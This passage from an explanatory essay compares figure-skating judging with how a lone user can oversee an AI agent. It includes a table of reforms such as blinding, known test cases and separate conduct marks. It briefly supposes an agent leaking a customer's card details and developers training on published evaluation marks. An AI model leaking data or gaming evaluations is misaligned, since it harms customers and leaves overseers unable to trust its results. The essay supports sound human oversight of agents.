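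Marking conduct separately from results fails if the evaluator simply adds the two marks. In skating, harder jumps can make up for weaker execution, as they did for Alysa Liu. An agent shouldn't be able to make up for leaking a customer's card details by finishing quickly, so conduct needs a minimum standard that no result can offset.

### What can a lone user do?

A person who approves an agent's steps has no panel to average and usually no neutral body to appoint a colleague. Some of the reforms still have a simple equivalent:

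| Reform | Error it addresses | When it fails | Version for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different views | Viewpoint error | The views hide the same faults | Open the cart or file as well as the log |
| Blinding | Reputation bias | Style reveals the author, or past failures matter | Useful only when choosing between agents |
| Trimming or medians | One wild mark | Errors are shared, or one reviewer is right | None |
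| Neutral appointment | Favouritism and pressure | The neutral body depends on those it judges | Look for independent tests |
| Known cases | Errors the panel shares | The cases are unrealistic or have wrong answers | Try the agent on a task already done by hand |
| Published marks | Undetected bias | Developers train on the marks | Keep a record of mistakes found later |
| Separate marks | A good result hiding bad conduct | A good result can offset bad conduct | Ask what else the agent changed |

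A lone user can also ask another AI model to check the agent's work. Strong models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies, so a second model that reads the same log may repeat the agent's mistake. The check will be more useful if the second model can inspect the cart directly, and if the user looks into its objections even when the agent's account seems convincing.
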